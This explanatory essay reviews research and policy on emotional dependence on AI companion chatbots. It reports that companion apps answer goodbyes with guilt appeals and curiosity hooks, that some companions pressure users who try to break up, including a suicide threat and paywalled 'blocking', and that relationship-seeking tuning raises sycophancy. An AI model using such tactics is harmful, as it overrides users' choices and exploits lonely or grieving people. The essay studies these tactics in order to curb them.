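Suppose a man has used ChatGPT at work for two years and never told it anything personal. Then his wife dies, and within a month he is talking to it every night until he falls asleep. A questionnaire at sign-up would have put him in the low-risk group, and software that detects signs of dependence would flag him only after he showed some. A safeguard built into the product would already be in place on the first night, without anyone examining his conversations.

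A separation or a serious illness could change someone's susceptibility just as quickly. Many of the Replika users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had started using it while lonely, grieving or losing a partner. In the year-long study by Suh and colleagues, problematic use was associated with people's loneliness at the time, not a year earlier. However, Folk and Dunn found that breakups and several other life events did not predict more social use of chatbots. They measured use rather than dependence, so it is still unclear whether these events make people more prone to dependence.

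### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. Across three chatbot datasets, users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and in more than half among some of the longest. An app can therefore often tell that someone wants to go.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. They rated 59 percent of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 27 percent for Character.AI and 14 percent for Chai. They found no manipulative replies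 from Flourish, a wellness app, so a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

These were new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps were probably not singling out lonely people. The audit can't show whether the companies intended the replies, which could also have come from how the models were trained or from characters that other users had written.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

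| Jessie's reply | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and less than a minute and a half.

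People who kept chatting after a manipulative reply did so out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Among 250 such conversations, 75 percent included another statement that the person wanted to leave, and 43 percent included a polite response. A company would record some of these messages as engagement even though the person was trying to end the conversation.

In another experiment, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't require a close bond. But neither experiment measured dependence or compared lonely people with others. De Freitas and colleagues leave the study of adolescents and attached users to future research. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas predicts that such tactics will work better on people who are more attached, because they have more to lose when the companion seems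 upset.

Companies may not abandon the most effective tactic, the curiosity message, on their own. When 1,137 other people read the replies, those who saw the arm-grabbing message were much more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral one (74 compared with 46 on a scale from 0 to 100), but those who saw the curiosity message were not (43). Complaints and cancellations would therefore discourage the crudest manipulation but not curiosity messages, which keep people in the app longest.

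### Companions that resist a breakup

Longer relationships can include stronger pressure. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used companion apps and others ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately began asking about its worries. Another participant's AI boyfriend would "block" her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more. When a third tried to break up with a possessive companion, it sent a message threatening suicide, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person.

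Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by using people's impulse to look after relationships. The interviews show how a companion can make leaving harder, but not how often this happens. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, and participants chose which chats to share. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the company may not have planned its behavior, but it could still have blocked the message.

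### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that design affects ordinary users. In this trial, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made one language model friendlier or more distant in small, controlled steps.

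A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out a reply. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that pushes replies toward jokes, claims of feeling and interest in the user. They added it to the model's activations in different amounts:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model's behavior was most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, normal at λ = 0, and cold and formal at λ = −1. An instruction to be friendly could have had a similar effect, but users can more easily get a model to abandon an instruction.

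The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race, to one of five values of λ. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two distant ones.

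| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Helpfulness (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) |
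| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) |

The friendlier versions increased attachment without being more helpful or improving people's health. They were 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of the week grew.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23 percent of participants came to like the AI less but miss it more, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. However, they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and sadness rose or fell, and chance alone would put 25 percent in each. The difference between conditions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Adding personal conversations increased the effect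 to one in 11, or about 9 points.

Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of λ = 0.5, and people found the most intense version off-putting. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so many commercial chatbots may have been fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment.

The effects were modest, and a single question measured sadness, so probably few of these participants were seriously dependent. The main results are also averages for the general population, so they show that people can respond to a chatbot's design without being especially susceptible, but not whether lonely or anxiously attached people respond more.

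### When a company changes a companion's personality

A company can also hurt attached users by suddenly making a chatbot less warm. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Companions that had flirted with users now replied, "let's change the subject."

The researchers later also studied OpenAI's August 2025 move to GPT-5, which many users found colder. Boles reports that they compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT forum. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20 percent in the Replika forum and 15 percent in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope."

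De Freitas notes that signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about either chatbot as someone they were attached to, so the updates did not affect everyone equally. People who post on Reddit are probably more involved than most users, and signs of poor mental health in their posts are not diagnoses. De Freitas suspects that personal differences and app design both play a part. He told Boles that he would expect even average users to react, though less strongly.

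### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who worked on heart disease, pointed out in the 1980s that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. A measure for everyone may therefore prevent the most cases, even though it does very little for each person. He called this the prevention paradox.

The following invented figures describe a million chatbot users.

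| Pattern | Group | Risk of dependence | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 100,000 at high risk | 5% | 5,000 |
| Gentle | 900,000 at low risk | 1% | 9,000 |
| Steep | 100,000 at high risk | 30% | 30,000 |
| Steep | 900,000 at low risk | 0.2% | 1,800 |

Suppose a targeted program prevents half the cases among the high-risk users it reaches, while a universal design change prevents a fifth of all cases.

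| Pattern | Targeted, reaching all high-risk users | Targeted, reaching a third of them | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2,500 prevented | about 830 | 2,800 |
| Steep | 15,000 | 5,000 | 6,360 |

In the gentle pattern, the universal change prevents more cases than targeting, even though it is much less effective per person. In the steep pattern, targeting clearly prevents more cases if the company can find the people at risk. If it finds only a third of them, the universal change prevents more.

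Low-risk users gain little from the change. In the gentle pattern, it lowers their risk of dependence from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, so 500 of them have to put up with it for one to avoid dependence. That is reasonable if the change hardly affects them, but not if it takes away something they value.

To prevent dependence, a company would have to predict it from what it can know beforehand, and on that basis risk seems to differ only modestly between users. Among Chinese users of companion chatbots, loneliness is so weakly linked to dependence that the loneliest fifth would be only about twice as likely as everyone else to be among the most dependent 5 percent. A few of the heaviest voice users did have a large share of the emotional conversations in the chatbot data, but those data describe people who are already emotionally involved.

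Several traits together might predict dependence better than any single trait. Signs that appear during use do seem to, since dependence after one week was by far the best predictor of dependence after four weeks in the ChatGPT trial. But by the time these signs appear, some dependence already exists, so the data support universal measures to prevent dependence and targeted ones to help people who have begun to show it.

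### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026). California requires three-hour reminders only for minors.

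The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot will do much. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their view that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment.

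They also worry that reminders could hurt. A woman who has just written that her chatbot is the only one who listens to her may feel more alone when reminded that nobody is there. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. She says a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

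This was an opinion paper, and nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether repeated reminders help or hurt lonely users. The Heidelberg experiments come closest. Students felt less close to a partner they knew was an AI, but they were told only once and might otherwise have believed they were talking to a human, whereas Replika users already know they are talking to an AI.

Researchers could randomly assign lonely companion users to a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, a neutral suggestion to take a break, or no message, then measure their mood that evening and their dependence months later. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also want research on how the reminders are worded. Until there are results, it would be sensible to give the reminder at the start of a conversation rather than in the middle of one when the user is distressed.

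### Breaks and delays

Most evidence on breaks comes from phone apps. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with the option not to open it, reduced openings by 57 percent. Smartwatch prompts also reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. Locking people out worked better than notifying them, though many found being locked out frustrating.

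A delay may work because it interrupts the habit of opening the app before a chat begins, whereas a three-hour reminder comes after the person has already spent the evening chatting. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists similar ideas from earlier research, including a breathing exercise and having to rotate the phone three times. These could help someone who opens Replika out of boredom, but someone in a panic will probably wait, and a delay could do real harm if they need a crisis line. An app could avoid this by showing the crisis number during the wait.

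### Bans on manipulation

Rules against manipulative goodbyes have better support than reminders, because experiments show that the tactics work and the app Flourish does without them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that a chatbot express no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, and that users be able to delete its memories. Chen and Hiniker also recommend that companions match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every message with a question.

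Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone, and AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI materially distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

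The second prohibition is targeted and fits emotional dependence poorly, since its list doesn't include loneliness, grief or attachment anxiety. Regulators might count severe depression as a disability, or isolation as a social situation, but a recently divorced man with a good job may well fall outside it. The first prohibition would protect him without anyone having to classify him. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the goodbye tactics match legal definitions of manipulation, including the Act's. Whether the tactics cause significant harm is a harder question. Keeping someone for eighty extra seconds surely doesn't, so a regulator would probably have to show how hearing such pleas every night for a year affects people.

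### Less flattery and gentler endings

Companies could also make chatbots less flattering. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard questions, its sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the most distant setting they tried to 89 percent at the most relationship-seeking one. Flattery and relationship-seeking may therefore be hard to separate.

One cause, they suggest, is that companies train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when a friendly chatbot seems most appealing. A company that asked the same people again after a month might choose a more restrained model, since participants in the trial grew to like the distant versions more. But a chatbot can also be too cold. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the other versions.

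Retiring a model carefully would help people who are already attached. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) argues that users get no closure when a companion changes or disappears, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. It recommends advance notice, a gradual wind-down and chat histories that users can keep. In March 2023, Replika instead let people who had joined before February return to the old version. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, and negative posts rose less than after Replika's sudden change. The notice may have helped, but ChatGPT users were also less likely to have lost a chatbot they saw as a romantic partner.

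### Paternalism, lost comfort and weak evidence

Many adults know what a companion chatbot is and want one anyway. An autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study paid $40 for a companion that talked as if it were autistic too, and said it helped his mental health. A rule against simulated life experience would take that away from him to protect someone else. Paternalism is a good objection to that rule but a poor one to a ban on manipulative goodbyes, because they override the user's decision to leave. The ban could still have exceptions, such as for someone who asks for a jealous character in a story.

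Universal measures could also remove comfort, since chatbots do relieve loneliness for a while. That loss may be small, because people in the British trial were no healthier after a month with the friendlier versions, and the small advantage in mood faded. But the trial compared chatbots with each other and averaged the results over everyone, so a warm chatbot could still matter a great deal to a few isolated people without changing the average.

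The evidence is also thin. No study has shown that removing manipulative goodbyes, or any other universal measure, makes fewer people dependent months later. Guingrich and Graziano found that three weeks with Replika had no significant average effect on social health, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that companions harm most users. Modest evidence is enough to justify removing manipulative goodbyes, because users lose nothing they value. A compulsory time limit for adults would need much more evidence.

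### A minimum for everyone and more for some

Some critics want companies to change chatbots fundamentally. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* calls on them to remove illusions of personality while researchers study the risks. *Tool or Companion?* likewise argues that warm, humanlike design exploits a basic human bias and may put many kinds of users at risk, particularly vulnerable ones. De Freitas is more moderate. He would keep the availability and empathy that make a companion comforting, but remove guilt appeals, simulated distress and abrupt updates. He thinks adolescents and bereaved older people may be especially vulnerable to these, but his remedy is to change the product.

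Other researchers would adapt protections to the user's situation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want to know when reminders should appear and when they should pause. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that hopes to detect when a relationship is becoming harmful, then warn the user or change the chatbot's replies. The team is studying court documents and simulated conversations, partly because real conversations are private. Such a system would produce false alarms, as any screening for a rare condition does.

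These approaches can work together. Every user would get a chatbot that lets them leave, doesn't plead or flatter, and doesn't change suddenly. Minors would get additional limits, and the chatbot would privately check in with adults who show signs of dependence and offer them help. The man whose wife died would have the protections that apply to every user before he told ChatGPT anything. If he later wrote that he couldn't sleep without it, ChatGPT could ask how his nights had been and help him find a bereavement group, without needing to know his age, diagnosis or attachment style.
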